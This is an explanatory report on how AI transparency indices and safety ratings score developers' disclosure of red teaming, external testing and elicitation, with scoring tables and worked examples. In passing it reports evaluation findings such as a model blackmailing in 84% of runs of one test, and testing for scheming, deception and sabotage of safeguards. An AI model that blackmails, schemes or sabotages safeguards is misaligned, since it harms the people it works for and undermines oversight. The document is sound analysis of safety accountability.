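# How transparency indices and safety ratings score AI developers' disclosure of red teaming

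## What are these indices, and what is red-team disclosure?

AI transparency indices and safety ratings are public scorecards that compare the companies building the most capable AI models. Outside researchers read what each company has published, sometimes send it a questionnaire, and turn the findings into points, percentages or letter grades. Four of them deal at least partly with how companies probe their models for dangerous behaviour. These are the *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM); the *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology; the ratings of SaferAI, a French non-profit that specialises in risk management; and AI Lab Watch, a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman.

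In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully or reveal dangerous abilities, so that the developer learns of weaknesses before attackers do. Red-team disclosure is what the developer publishes about this testing, including who did it, what access and how much time they had, what they looked for, what methods they used, and what they found. Most of it appears in the system card (some companies call it a model card), which accompanies a new model and reports its tests, risks and safeguards. Some may also appear in the company's safety framework, its published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a threshold.

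### Red teaming and related kinds of testing

The Future of Life Institute compiled grading sheets for its July 2026 edition on one flagship model from each of nine companies, and most of the examples here come from those sheets. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts red-team it to see whether it could help with known biological and chemical weapons. They found the model good at synthesizing published literature but weak at tasks that called for a new approach. It needed "significant guidance" from the expert before it produced anything close to a catastrophic scenario.

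A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can help with serious harm, such as weapons development or cyberattacks. It is often a fixed exam. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI used three troubleshooting questions on each of 52 laboratory protocols and compared the model with twelve people with PhDs; an expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4%. Anyone with the questions can repeat such an exam on the next model, while an expert's improvised conversation is harder to repeat.

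The two practices overlap. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists red teaming as one method of model evaluation, along with question sets, benchmarks and human uplift trials, and Anthropic's eleven experts were working on such an evaluation. But red teamers also attack safeguards. Someone who finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse, learns that the refusals are weak but may learn nothing new about the model's capabilities.

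Human uplift trials come closer to measuring real-world harm. They are controlled studies of how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model. Panoplia Laboratories ran one in a physical laboratory, giving some novices access to language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others only the internet.

In external pre-deployment testing, people outside the company test a model before its public release. For GPT-5.5, Apollo Research looked for scheming and deception, SecureBio tested the model's biological capabilities, and Irregular tested its hacking. Government institutes in the United States and Britain also ran their own tests.

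Independent review, which readers easily confuse with outside testing, means checking the developer's own evaluations and the conclusions the developer drew from them. Britain's AI Security Institute did outside testing when it ran its own cyber tests on Opus 4.7. It would have done independent review if it had read the transcripts of Anthropic's eleven experts and judged whether they supported the company's verdict on weapons risk. The July 2026 sheets provide no example of independent review, since the entry for all nine companies is "Not Mentioned". The closest upcoming requirement is in an Illinois law, SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The audit covers whether a developer has met its obligations under the law, including those on its safety framework, which is narrower than assessing the quality of its tests.

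Bug bounties open the search to more people by paying them for what they find. From April to June 2026, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak, a single attack that would get past GPT-5.5's safeguards on all five questions in a biology set. A non-disclosure agreement covered every prompt, answer and finding, so outsiders could know that the programme existed but little about its results. xAI's bounty covers ordinary security flaws and excludes model behaviour, so it isn't red teaming in the sense used here.

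### What a full disclosure would contain

No law or index sets out a complete list, so the one below combines what the Future of Life Institute looks for in outside testing with the EU code's provisions on access, time and elicitation. It adds how a result changed with safeguards and what went untested, because readers need both to interpret the result.

1. The testers and their independence. This means their names or at least their qualifications, who paid them, any governance or commercial ties to the developer, and whether they may publish without its approval. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and they need its permission to publish results from the period before release.
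2. The model version. Testers often work on a checkpoint, a snapshot of a model still in development. Google went on changing Gemini 3.1 Pro after the last round of safety evaluations, and described the changes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta released the version they had tested.
3. Access. Testers may get the ordinary product, a version with its filters switched off, or a "helpful-only" model that never learned to refuse. Some can also read the model's chain of thought, its written-out reasoning. OpenAI gave outside testers a helpful-only version; Google's testers had a version without the filters relevant to their field.
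4. Time. At both OpenAI and Google the longest continuous access for any outside tester was between two and three weeks. The date matters as well as the duration: OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5.5 finished only after the model was already in broad use inside the company.
5. Scope. A disclosure should state which dangers each group examined. The outside testing listed for Opus 4.7 covers cyberattacks and misalignment, and not biology.
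6. Method and elicitation. Elicitation is the set of tools, prompts, computing time and model variants that testers use to bring out a model's full abilities.
7. Results before and after safeguards. Meta judged that its Muse Spark model without mitigations met the "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological threats, and that mitigations brought the remaining risk down to "moderate or lower". Either half of that alone would mislead.
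8. What nobody tested, and why. Google left two tasks out of a research-engineering benchmark because they needed internet access, and disclosed both the omission and the reason.

Elicitation is the item a casual reader is most likely to skip, but it can change a headline number severalfold. A common measure, "pass@k", is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each independent attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, the model's chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 10%, one attempt gives 10% and twelve attempts give about 72%, so readers can't compare scores without knowing *k*. OpenAI used pass@12 for GPT-5.5's hacking challenges. Anthropic reported pass@1 on a hacking benchmark called Cybench, averaging over ten trials per challenge, and Meta reported a range from pass@1 to pass@30.

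State laws require developers to disclose much less than the eight items. Provisions in California, New York and Illinois require a large developer releasing a new frontier model to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which third parties took part. Some of these provisions had not yet taken effect in mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute's summary of them does not mention length of access, model variant or elicitation.

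### Disclosure, practice and quality

A scorecard may measure whether a company disclosed a test, whether it ran the test, or whether it ran the test well. A company can score well on one of these and poorly on another, and much of the difficulty in interpreting the indices comes from confusing them.

The Future of Life Institute concludes in its summary that no company "conducts" human uplift trials for its flagship model. Anthropic stated that its evaluations of Opus 4.7 did not include one. For the other eight companies, the institute recorded only that their documents did not mention a trial, so it inferred the conclusion from what they left out. That inference may well be right, but the institute concedes that companies control what they disclose, that this makes poor transparency hard to tell from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

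A score can understate or overstate what a company does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind SaferAI's ratings, points out that a company with strong internal practices and thin documentation may score lower than one that does less but documents it better. A company may also fail to do what it promised. The paper notes that xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card.

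Quality is even harder to assess. Stelling and colleagues say they score whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. A company could earn credit for defining a danger threshold but set it too high to catch anything, or for hiring auditors who lack the expertise to audit. Red teaming has the same problem. A count of eleven experts alone doesn't show how practised they were at drawing out what a model can do, or whether they had an afternoon or a month. Access, time and elicitation belong on the list because disclosing them lets an outsider form some view of quality.

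### The four instruments

The Stanford index focuses most directly on disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators that range from training data and computing power to the effects of a model in use, so risk testing is only a small part of the index. The scores are based on a transparency report for each company. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the index team compiled the other six, using an AI agent to look for material it had missed.

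The Future of Life Institute aims to grade companies' conduct with its index. A panel of seven experts awards letter grades after reading the evidence, which includes answers to a 35-question survey. Five of the nine companies returned the survey. The first of the index's four editions had 42 indicators, according to *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard* in Tom's Guide, and the July 2026 edition had 37.

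SaferAI now rates companies only on their written policies. Its first ratings, described in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, were grades out of 5 based on all public documents, including system cards. Stelling and colleagues say SaferAI narrowed the scope partly because model cards vary in depth, even between models from one company, and partly because a card may record something a company did once and has since dropped. A red-team report that appears only in a system card therefore earns nothing in the current ratings, however thorough it is.

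AI Lab Watch is closer in aim to the Future of Life Institute's index. Stein-Perlman (2025) used public information to track what seven companies were doing about safety, and weighted his criteria by how much he thought each mattered. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, the post announcing the second version, he wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mainly as a collection of information. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, according to a notice on it.

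| | Foundation Model Transparency Index | AI Safety Index | SaferAI ratings | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Stanford CRFM, with researchers at other universities | Future of Life Institute | SaferAI | Zach Stein-Perlman |
| Object of the scoring | Public information about a company and its flagship model | Company conduct | Written safety frameworks | Company conduct |
| Companies | 13 | 9 | 12 (in the 2025 paper) | 7 |
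| Number of items | 100 indicators | 37 indicators in six domains | 65 weighted criteria in four dimensions | Weighted criteria, in categories |
| Scale | 0 to 100 | Letter grades, F to A+ | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% |
| Source of evidence | Transparency reports by the company or the index team | Public documents, press reports, company survey | Text of the frameworks | Public information |
| Editions | October 2023, May 2024, December 2025 | Four, the last three in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026 | First ratings in 2024; 65 criteria since July 2025 | Two scorecards; the second replaced the first |
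| Latest update | December 2025 | July 2026 | July 2026 | 15 September 2025 |

The update dates for SaferAI and AI Lab Watch come from the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 edition. The institute also borrows from both. Its section on safety frameworks uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence, and its section on existential safety draws on Stein-Perlman's tracking of safety research. The institute's own panel assigns the grades, but because of this shared material, agreement among the three about a company is not fully independent evidence.

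The choice of what to score can reverse a ranking. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that they focused only on framework commitments.

None of the four publishes a single score for red-team disclosure, so a reader who wants one has to assemble it from parts that aren't easily combined. The Stanford index has a handful of relevant indicators among its hundred. SaferAI has a criterion on open-ended red teaming for unknown risks, plus others on outside evaluation and audit, and AI Lab Watch has relevant criteria among many on other subjects. The AI Safety Index comes closest, with six indicators on risk assessment that cover nearly all the practices described above. But each panellist gives a company one letter grade for the whole group, with no fixed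 weights, so a C+ there can't be broken down into separate grades for outside testing and elicitation.

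## How does the Foundation Model Transparency Index score red-team disclosure?

The Stanford index credits what developers publish about red teaming mainly through the five indicators in its Risks subdomain, although no indicator in the index has red teaming in its name. Three other relevant indicators cover bug bounties, legal protection for outside researchers, and the effect of safeguards. The eight indicators are worth 8 points out of 100.

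### From indicator to score

Each indicator is a yes-or-no question worth one point. Wan and colleagues give each one a short definition, notes on what satisfies it, and an invented example of a good answer. They drafted the 2025 set between January and March that year, and outside reviewers and the index's advisory board then commented on it. Of the 100 indicators, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, 30 (including the Risks indicators) concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use afterwards.

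In late April the index team contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to write a transparency report. Each of the seven chose its flagship model as of May 2025 in consultation with the team. The team considered the resources spent on a model, its capabilities and its effect on society. OpenAI's score is therefore based on o3, Google's on Gemini 2.5 and IBM's on Granite 3.3.

The seven companies had four weeks, or up to six with an extension, to answer all 100 questions. A company may include previously unpublished information in its report, so it can earn a point for red teaming that none of its system cards mentions. For the other six companies, the team drew on websites, code repositories, model cards, papers and filings with regulators. An AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude 4 helped with this search, and people checked what it found.

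Two team members then independently scored each of the 1,300 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on about nine in ten and settled the rest by discussion. Every company, including those that had not written a report, received its draft scores and had a week to send a first reply. Many went on to argue their case by email or in meetings, and these exchanges raised the average score by almost ten points. The published reports include some of the correspondence, such as a request in Anthropic's entry on safeguards that the team say which risks it thought lacked before-and-after results. The final score is the total number of points, with every indicator counting equally.

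### The five Risks indicators

Each company's report gives the full rule for every indicator, the company's disclosure, the score and the reason for the score. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, *OpenAI Transparency Report* and *IBM Transparency Report* show how the scorers applied the rules to very different disclosures.

To earn the risks taxonomy point, a developer must publish a complete list of the risks it considered while building the model, including any that don't apply to the finished product. The example answer lists misinformation, harassment, cybersecurity, bioweapons design and the exposure of personal information without explaining them. The rule sets no minimum length or severity. OpenAI earned the point with the three categories in its safety framework: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. IBM earned it with seven categories,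 from explicit content to leaks of personal data, with no separate category for weapons development or cyberattacks. Anthropic's much longer list includes both, along with hidden goals, deception and attempts by a model to sabotage safeguards.

A developer earns the risks evaluation point by testing the model before release and publishing the results when it releases the model. The results must be "precise quantifications" of the model's behaviour and cover a majority of the risks on the developer's own list. The example answer reports an attack success rate for each risk, which is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful response, using the public benchmark HarmBench.

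Each developer is scored against its own list of risks, so a short list is easier to cover. IBM's seven risks match the seven categories of AttaQ, a benchmark from its own research arm, so one test covered them all. The scores for Granite 3.0 ranged from 0.81 to 0.87, where higher is safer. The scorers awarded the point even though IBM's flagship was Granite 3.3. Anthropic also received one point, for an entry with dozens of results, including 22 of 39 challenges solved on the hacking benchmark Cybench and blackmail in 84% of the runs of one test.

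The requirement for numbers also limits how much credit expert red teaming can earn. The consultancy Deloitte red-teamed the Claude 4 models and found Claude Sonnet 4 about level with its predecessor and clearly below Claude Opus 4. Stanford CRFM cites this work under the two indicators on outside testers but not in the evaluation results. A verdict in words, such as the one Anthropic's eleven experts later gave on Opus 4.7, would probably add nothing to the score under the evaluation rule, even if it helped readers understand the danger.

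External reproducibility of risks evaluation is the strictest of the five indicators. The developer must release open-source code and prompts that let an outsider reproduce its results on all its risk evaluations. The code can differ from what the company uses internally. IBM earned the point by linking to the AttaQ prompts and a snippet of code. Anthropic and OpenAI each used some public tests but did not earn it, because their other tests remained private. For example, OpenAI's public repositories did not seem to cover its cyber range, a simulated network on which a model attempts a whole attack.

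Anthropic gave two reasons for keeping tests private: some contain dangerous information, and published questions can end up in a model's training data, which would spoil the test. Both are good reasons, particularly for tests of weapons knowledge. But because the rule covers all tests, adding a private test to a set of public ones would lose the point. A developer that uses confidential questions to examine severe dangers therefore has almost no chance of earning the point, while a developer that runs only one public benchmark can earn it by providing a link.

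The pre-deployment risk evaluation indicator covers testers who are significantly or fully independent of the developer. To earn the point, the developer must name the testers and disclose any payment and the terms of the work, such as who controls the publication of results. It can also earn the point by stating that no outsider tested the model before release. The developer may omit terms covered by a confidentiality agreement, but must still name every tester. In the example answer, the evaluation group METR decides whether and what to publish, the developer sees the results first, and neither pays the other.

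To earn the external risk evaluation point, a developer must disclose how many companies, non-profits, government bodies, independent contractors and researchers it has contracted to evaluate risks, or state that it has no such contracts. The point's name is confusing because the rule is not limited to outside organisations or to tests before release. The example answer gives four numbers without naming any of the parties.

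The scorers applied this rule leniently. They gave OpenAI the point for disclosing "two contracted parties", citing the American and British government institutes, although the same system card also named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as testers. Another indicator, on specialised access, requires statistics on everyone who gets early or deeper access to a model. Stanford CRFM considered much the same evidence for that indicator but gave OpenAI no point because it was unclear whether the list was complete, which is equally unclear for the contractors.

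The five rules cover the testers' identity and independence well, but they cover much of the rest of the fuller list of what a disclosure should contain poorly. None gives credit for reporting how long outside testers had, which version of the model they tested, whether its filters were off, or what nobody tested. Elicitation counts only to the extent that published code reveals it. Neither indicator on outside testers requires developers to report what those testers found. IBM earned both points with answers that contain no results from its red teamers.

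### Safeguards, bug bounties and safe harbour

The mitigations efficacy indicator, in the neighbouring subdomain on model mitigations, requires the results of risk evaluations before and after the developer applies its post-training safeguards. In the example answer, the success rate of attacks seeking help with bioweapons falls from 0.62 to 0.12. OpenAI earned the point by comparing a "helpful-only" version of o3 with the version it launched. Anthropic reported that its new safeguards for Opus 4 blocked every harmful response when it reran its biology prompts. Anthropic had no such comparison for chemical, radiological or nuclear risks, but the scorers accepted results for most of its safeguards.

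IBM also received the point, though it reported no such results. It explained that the benchmarks don't suit its model before safety training, because at that stage it is a base model that hasn't yet learned to follow instructions. The scorers applied an exception for developers who report that they do "not mitigate risk in this way". But two indicators earlier, IBM had stated that it does mitigate risk through supervised fine-tuning, or training on examples of good answers. Wan and colleagues count IBM among three companies that disclose evaluations of their safeguards' efficacy, but on the evidence in the reports, only two do.

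To earn the AI bug bounty point, a developer must publish which flaws are in and out of scope, how to submit them, and what the rewards are. Anthropic was running a bounty that covered Opus 4 on HackerOne, a platform for such programmes, but got no point because the terms were not public. OpenAI got the point, and this is one of only two indicators on which it succeeded and Anthropic failed. A company can also earn the point by disclosing that it has no bounty, so a company without one could score higher than Anthropic on this indicator. Developers do not have to publish what participants find, so a programme like OpenAI's later biology bounty, with public terms and secret findings, could probably still qualify.

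A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against people who test its systems in good faith. Under the index's scoring rule, a proper safe harbour covers flaws in AI behaviour as well as ordinary security holes, and it depends on how researchers behave, not on the company's discretion. But a company can earn the point just by clearly describing its policy "or lack thereof". Anthropic's policy applies to researchers who act in good faith "in our sole determination" and excludes model testing and content issues, so it does not protect people who jailbreak its models for research. Stanford CRFM awarded Anthropic the point because the company had made the exclusion clear.

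Developers can also earn credit for red teaming under an indicator on coordination with governments after release. Anthropic got that point by describing how American and British government red teamers found vulnerabilities in its safeguards before and after deployment.

Five of the eight indicators considered here give credit for disclosing that a practice doesn't exist: pre-deployment risk evaluation, external risk evaluation, mitigations efficacy, bug bounties and safe harbour. A developer could earn five points by stating that it did none of these things, but would earn none if it did them all without disclosing them. This is defensible for a transparency index, since the public learns something from a developer's admission that it lacks a practice. Few companies have earned points this way. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI scored zero on all seven indicators in the post-deployment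 monitoring subdomain, which includes bug bounties and safe harbour, though a sentence on each of those two would have earned them two points.

### The risk indicators of 2023 and 2024

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) scored 14 developers on the same 100 indicators as the 2023 edition. The indicators, including those on risk, changed only once, in 2025.

| Subject | 2023 and 2024 | 2025 |
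|---|---|---|
| List of risks | Enumerate the risks and make them understandable to lay readers | Publish a complete list of the risks considered |
| Developer's own tests | Separate treatment of unintentional harm, such as bias, and malicious use, such as disinformation | One indicator, covering a majority of the listed risks |
| Reproducibility | No clear standard | Open-source code and prompts for all risk evaluations |
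| Outside testing | Whether external parties evaluate risk | One indicator on independent testers, terms and payment; another on the number of contracted parties |
| Limitations and trustworthiness | Subdomains of their own | Part of Risks |
| Bug bounty and safe harbour | No subdomain on monitoring after release | New indicators |

Some of these changes made points harder to earn. Under the old rules, a developer could get credit for outside testing without disclosing what it paid. Wan and colleagues deliberately made the criteria stricter because earlier editions had given points for useless disclosures, such as a company's description of its language model as capable of "text generation".

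Merging the two kinds of harm may have made the evaluation point easier to earn in one respect. A developer that lists mostly unintentional harms can now cover a majority of its list without testing for misuse.

Between 2024 and 2025, the team kept only nine of the index's 100 indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and added 55. A company's Risks percentages for the two years are therefore not directly comparable, and neither are the average total scores, which fell from 58 to 41.

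### The 2025 results

The December 2025 edition is the newest on the index's page, and Wan and colleagues published their paper on it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. Its scores describe models that were current in May 2025, so they do not cover the testing of later models such as Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

The subdomain has five indicators, so each point is worth 20%. IBM scored 100%. Anthropic, OpenAI and the Israeli developer AI21 Labs scored 60%. Amazon and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, scored 40%. DeepSeek, Google and Meta scored 20%, and Alibaba, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI scored 0%.

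IBM scored 5 points, three companies scored 3 each, two scored 2 each, and three scored 1 each. The total is 21 out of a possible 65 points, or 32%.

For four of the five indicators, Wan and colleagues report how many companies earned the point. Nine disclosed a taxonomy, four disclosed a risk evaluation, one disclosed a reproducible evaluation, and five disclosed the parties they had contracted. These add up to 19 of the 21 points awarded, so the other two were for pre-deployment risk evaluation.

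One of the two is IBM's, since IBM earned every point in the subdomain. The other must be Writer's. Writer has two points, and Wan and colleagues do not name it for risk evaluation, reproducibility or contracted evaluators, so its points must be for taxonomy and pre-deployment. Every other company's points can then be worked out, and the taxonomy column adds up to the expected nine.

| Company | Risks taxonomy | Risks evaluation | External reproducibility | Pre-deployment risk evaluation | External risk evaluation | Total |
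|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| AI21 Labs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Amazon | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Writer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Google | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Meta | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Alibaba, Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
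| All companies | 9 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 21 |

The rows for IBM, Anthropic and OpenAI match the decisions in their reports. The other rows were inferred by arithmetic, so they rely on Wan and colleagues' list of companies being correct.

Nearly half of the 21 points are for lists of risks, the easiest of the five disclosures to make. DeepSeek, Google and Meta each earned only that point. Google also described releasing models to "trusted testers" outside the company before a wider launch, but it earned credit for that under an indicator on the stages of release. Wan and colleagues include Google among the major companies that don't disclose whom they contract to evaluate risk.

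Twelve of the 13 companies earned the point for publishing capability evaluations, but only four earned the point for risk evaluations. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because good capability results help sell a model, while published risks could expose the company to lawsuits. That is plausible, but the risks point is also harder to earn. A developer gets the capabilities point for any clear evaluation of several capabilities, even an incomplete one, but gets the risks point only if its evaluations cover most of the risks it lists. This stricter rule explains some of the gap, though the published totals don't show how much.

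### Why Anthropic and OpenAI missed the pre-deployment point

The short definition of pre-deployment risk evaluation requires only that the developer disclose the external entities that tested the model. Anthropic and OpenAI would both have passed under that definition, but they failed because the notes also require developers to disclose the terms and payments involved.

Stanford CRFM acknowledged that Anthropic had named its testers but gave it a zero because it had not disclosed the terms of engagement. The named testers were Apollo Research, which examined an early version of Opus 4 for sabotage; Eleos AI Research, which studied the model's possible welfare; Deloitte; the US National Nuclear Security Administration; and the American and British government institutes. Anthropic had also disclosed that the nuclear agency shares only high-level metrics and guidance with it, to protect secret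 information.

OpenAI named five organisations and reported what most of them had examined. It also reported that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final launch candidates. Details on scope and model version are among the most useful things a reader can learn about a test, but OpenAI received no credit for them here because it left out the terms and the financial arrangements.

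IBM's successful answer covers those matters. IBM pays two security firms, Robust Intelligence and HiddenLayer, to red-team some Granite models before release. The firms deliver their results directly to IBM, which has no control over them. IBM also gives free early access to Salesforce and LMSYS, which run public leaderboards, and may decline to have a result published after seeing it. Disclosing a term that lets a developer withhold a poor score satisfies the rule as well as disclosing one that guarantees publication.

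IBM disclosed less than OpenAI about the testing itself. It did not specify which Granite models the two firms tested before release. Under the neighbouring indicator, it described HiddenLayer's work as manual red teaming of Granite-vision, but the index lists the flagship, Granite 3.3, as a model that takes only text. The only manual red teaming in IBM's answers may therefore have been of a different model from the one the index assessed.

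Writer's point alone does not establish that anyone outside the company tested its model, because a company can earn the point either by naming its outside testers and their terms or by stating that it had none.

OpenAI has since disclosed its payment and publication terms for outside assessors. If the index's next edition keeps this scoring rule, OpenAI could gain the point for disclosing that it can stop assessors from publishing.

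## How does the AI Safety Index grade red teaming and external testing?

The Future of Life Institute's index relies on expert judgement, whereas Stanford's applies yes-or-no rules. A panel reads a file of evidence about each company and gives the company one letter grade for Risk Assessment, a domain that covers all its risk testing, including red teaming. In the July 2026 edition, the latest the institute lists, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ in this domain. Meta received a D+ and xAI a D-. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai each received an F.

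### From evidence to letter grade

The institute chose the nine companies partly by their rankings on 11 April 2026 on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models. It also considered their continuing investment in frontier models and made sure to include companies from North America, Europe and Asia. It scored one flagship model per company. Anthropic's grade is therefore based on tests of Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic described as less capable than its Claude Mythos Preview.

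On 20 April the institute emailed the companies its survey. It asked who outside the company tested models before release, what ties these testers had to the company, what access they got and for how long, how many queries they could run, and whether they could publish. It also asked whether the testers finished before staff across the company began using the model. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied.

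A company's survey response can show whether it did no external testing or just didn't disclose any. Z.ai replied that it had commissioned none, whereas for Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral the institute could only report finding no public mention of it. But the survey's questions on testing don't cover human uplift trials or independent review, the two practices that the institute found at no company for the models it scored. A direct question might have settled whether these practices were absent or undisclosed.

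Even Z.ai's "no" is slightly uncertain, because it may refer to GLM-4.6 rather than GLM-5, the model the institute scored. The institute asked about each company's most capable public model, but the printed survey lists older ones, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4.6. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google referred to their newer models in their replies, while Z.ai ticked its answer without naming a model.

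Staff combined the survey answers with system cards, research papers, policies and press reports in grading sheets. They stopped collecting evidence and sent the sheets to the panel on 3 June. For each indicator, a sheet gives a definition, the reason for including it, any relevant laws and codes, and a column of evidence for each company. Under biological risk, for example, the column for GPT-5.5 gives OpenAI's verdict under its own safety framework, its reasons, a list of the tests and some details of method. The sheets link to the original documents, but reviewers who don't follow the links see only the staff's summary of a system card.

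The panel's seven members include computer scientists Stuart Russell of Berkeley and David Krueger of the University of Montreal, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several members share significant concerns about advanced AI. Reviewers grade only the domains within their expertise, so fewer than seven people may have graded Risk Assessment. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

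Each reviewer gives a letter grade, with an optional plus or minus, using a scale that sets a one-line standard for each letter. On the institute's scale for Risk Assessment, an A requires "strong validity, reproducibility, and independent review". A B allows for "limited external review", a C for "little external input", and a D for "no external review". An F means "No credible assessment". Each standard also addresses harm, from "no serious harm potential" for an A to "serious harm uncontrolled" for an F.

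If the scale is read literally, none of the nine companies can earn an A, because the institute found no independent review at any of them. The scale also combines how well a company tests its model with how dangerous the model is. A company that tested thoroughly and reported an alarming result could lose marks under the harm clause.

The index sets no fixed weights within a domain, so one reviewer may treat the lack of uplift trials as decisive while another barely counts it. Staff then convert the letter grades to numbers and average them. An A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7, a B+ 3.3, and so on down to 0 for an F. If three reviewers gave a company a B (3.0), a C (2.0) and a D+ (1.3), its domain score would be 2.1.

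The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, and Mistral came last with 0.33. The institute must be averaging unrounded domain scores, because Anthropic's six published letter grades average only 2.55. A company that raised its Risk Assessment score by a full letter would gain about 0.17 points overall, less than half of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

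None of the ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain covers test reports. They cover such things as publishing system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its model), signing voluntary commitments, reporting incidents, returning the institute's own survey, and taking positions on safety laws. The grades in this domain, a B+ for Anthropic and a B- each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are therefore not evidence of how well the companies report their red teaming.

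The index counts reports of a company's own red teaming, and of outside testing, under Risk Assessment. Red teaming also comes up in two other domains. Current Harms, which deals with how a model behaved, includes evidence from benchmarks that attack a model with hostile prompts. Safety Frameworks, which deals with what a company promised, uses criteria from SaferAI that cover red teaming as a way to identify risks.

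### The six indicators

Three of the six indicators cover a company's own testing, and the other three cover work by outsiders. The institute restricts all of them to "implemented assessments, not stated commitments".

The first is dangerous-capability evaluations, where reviewers consider whether a company systematically tested its model for severe risks before release. The sheets group the evidence into five areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, automated AI research, scheming and misalignment, and manipulation. Expert red teaming counts here, as do exams and simulations. Google DeepMind, for example, used red-teaming scenarios that its experts had divided by stage of attack, and compared the results with what someone could get from the web.

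Whether a test counts depends on what the company used it for. Z.ai published a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. The institute noted that the score was unrelated to risk assessment. Anthropic ran the same benchmark on Opus 4.7 as part of its cyber risk assessment, and the institute listed that test as evidence.

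Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported tests in all five areas. The sheets show no separate manipulation tests for OpenAI or Meta. Two reviewers still singled out OpenAI for its broad coverage, and the institute's summary mentions the gap only for Meta. xAI covered manipulation and deception together but reported nothing on automated AI research, which helps explain why one reviewer saw "gaping holes" in its testing.

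The elicitation indicator deals most directly with disclosure, since it covers how clearly a company explains its methods. OpenAI described repeated attempts, tools for acting on a computer, models with reduced refusals and, in outside researchers' work, open-ended probing. Meta was similarly specific, reporting that it allowed up to 100 submitted answers per challenge on the hacking benchmark Cybench. xAI mentioned only that it had used model versions without safeguards.

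Most of the institute's evidence on Google DeepMind comes from a report on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro. The system card for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, covers extra computing time but refers readers elsewhere for more detail, so the institute used the earlier report for the tools and prompting methods. That is a reasonable reading of what Google published, but some methods may have changed between the two models.

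OpenAI said in its survey reply that its elicitation for GPT-5.5 included no task-specific fine-tuning, which would have meant training a version to excel at dangerous tasks and then testing it. OpenAI argued that a helpful-only model is enough when the public can't access a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It had done such training in biology and hacking for gpt-oss, whose weights it released. The argument holds for misuse by ordinary customers, but it is less reassuring about someone who steals the weights.

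For human uplift trials, the institute looks for controlled experiments with realistic tasks, relevant experts and published methods, preferably on a model without safety filters. Anthropic had run two such trials for Opus 4.6, the model before the one scored. In one, PhD-level experts tried to work out the steps for reconstructing a difficult virus. OpenAI had mentioned no randomised trial in its documents since GPT-5's system card, and Google cited the Panoplia trial, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

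Google DeepMind ran one controlled study with people for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which measured whether the model could change participants' beliefs. The highest odds ratio was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. This means the odds of an outcome were 3.6 times as high as in the comparison group. The study doesn't meet the institute's definition of an uplift trial because it didn't test whether the model made anyone better at causing harm.

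For independent review, the institute looks at the reviewers' conflicts of interest, their access to data and logs, their right to repeat tests, and whether their findings are published unredacted. It includes this indicator because developers design their own tests and decide what to reveal, which gives them a reason to choose lenient conditions or underreport alarming results. Anthropic commits to third-party audits in its safety framework, but commitments don't count towards the grade in this domain.

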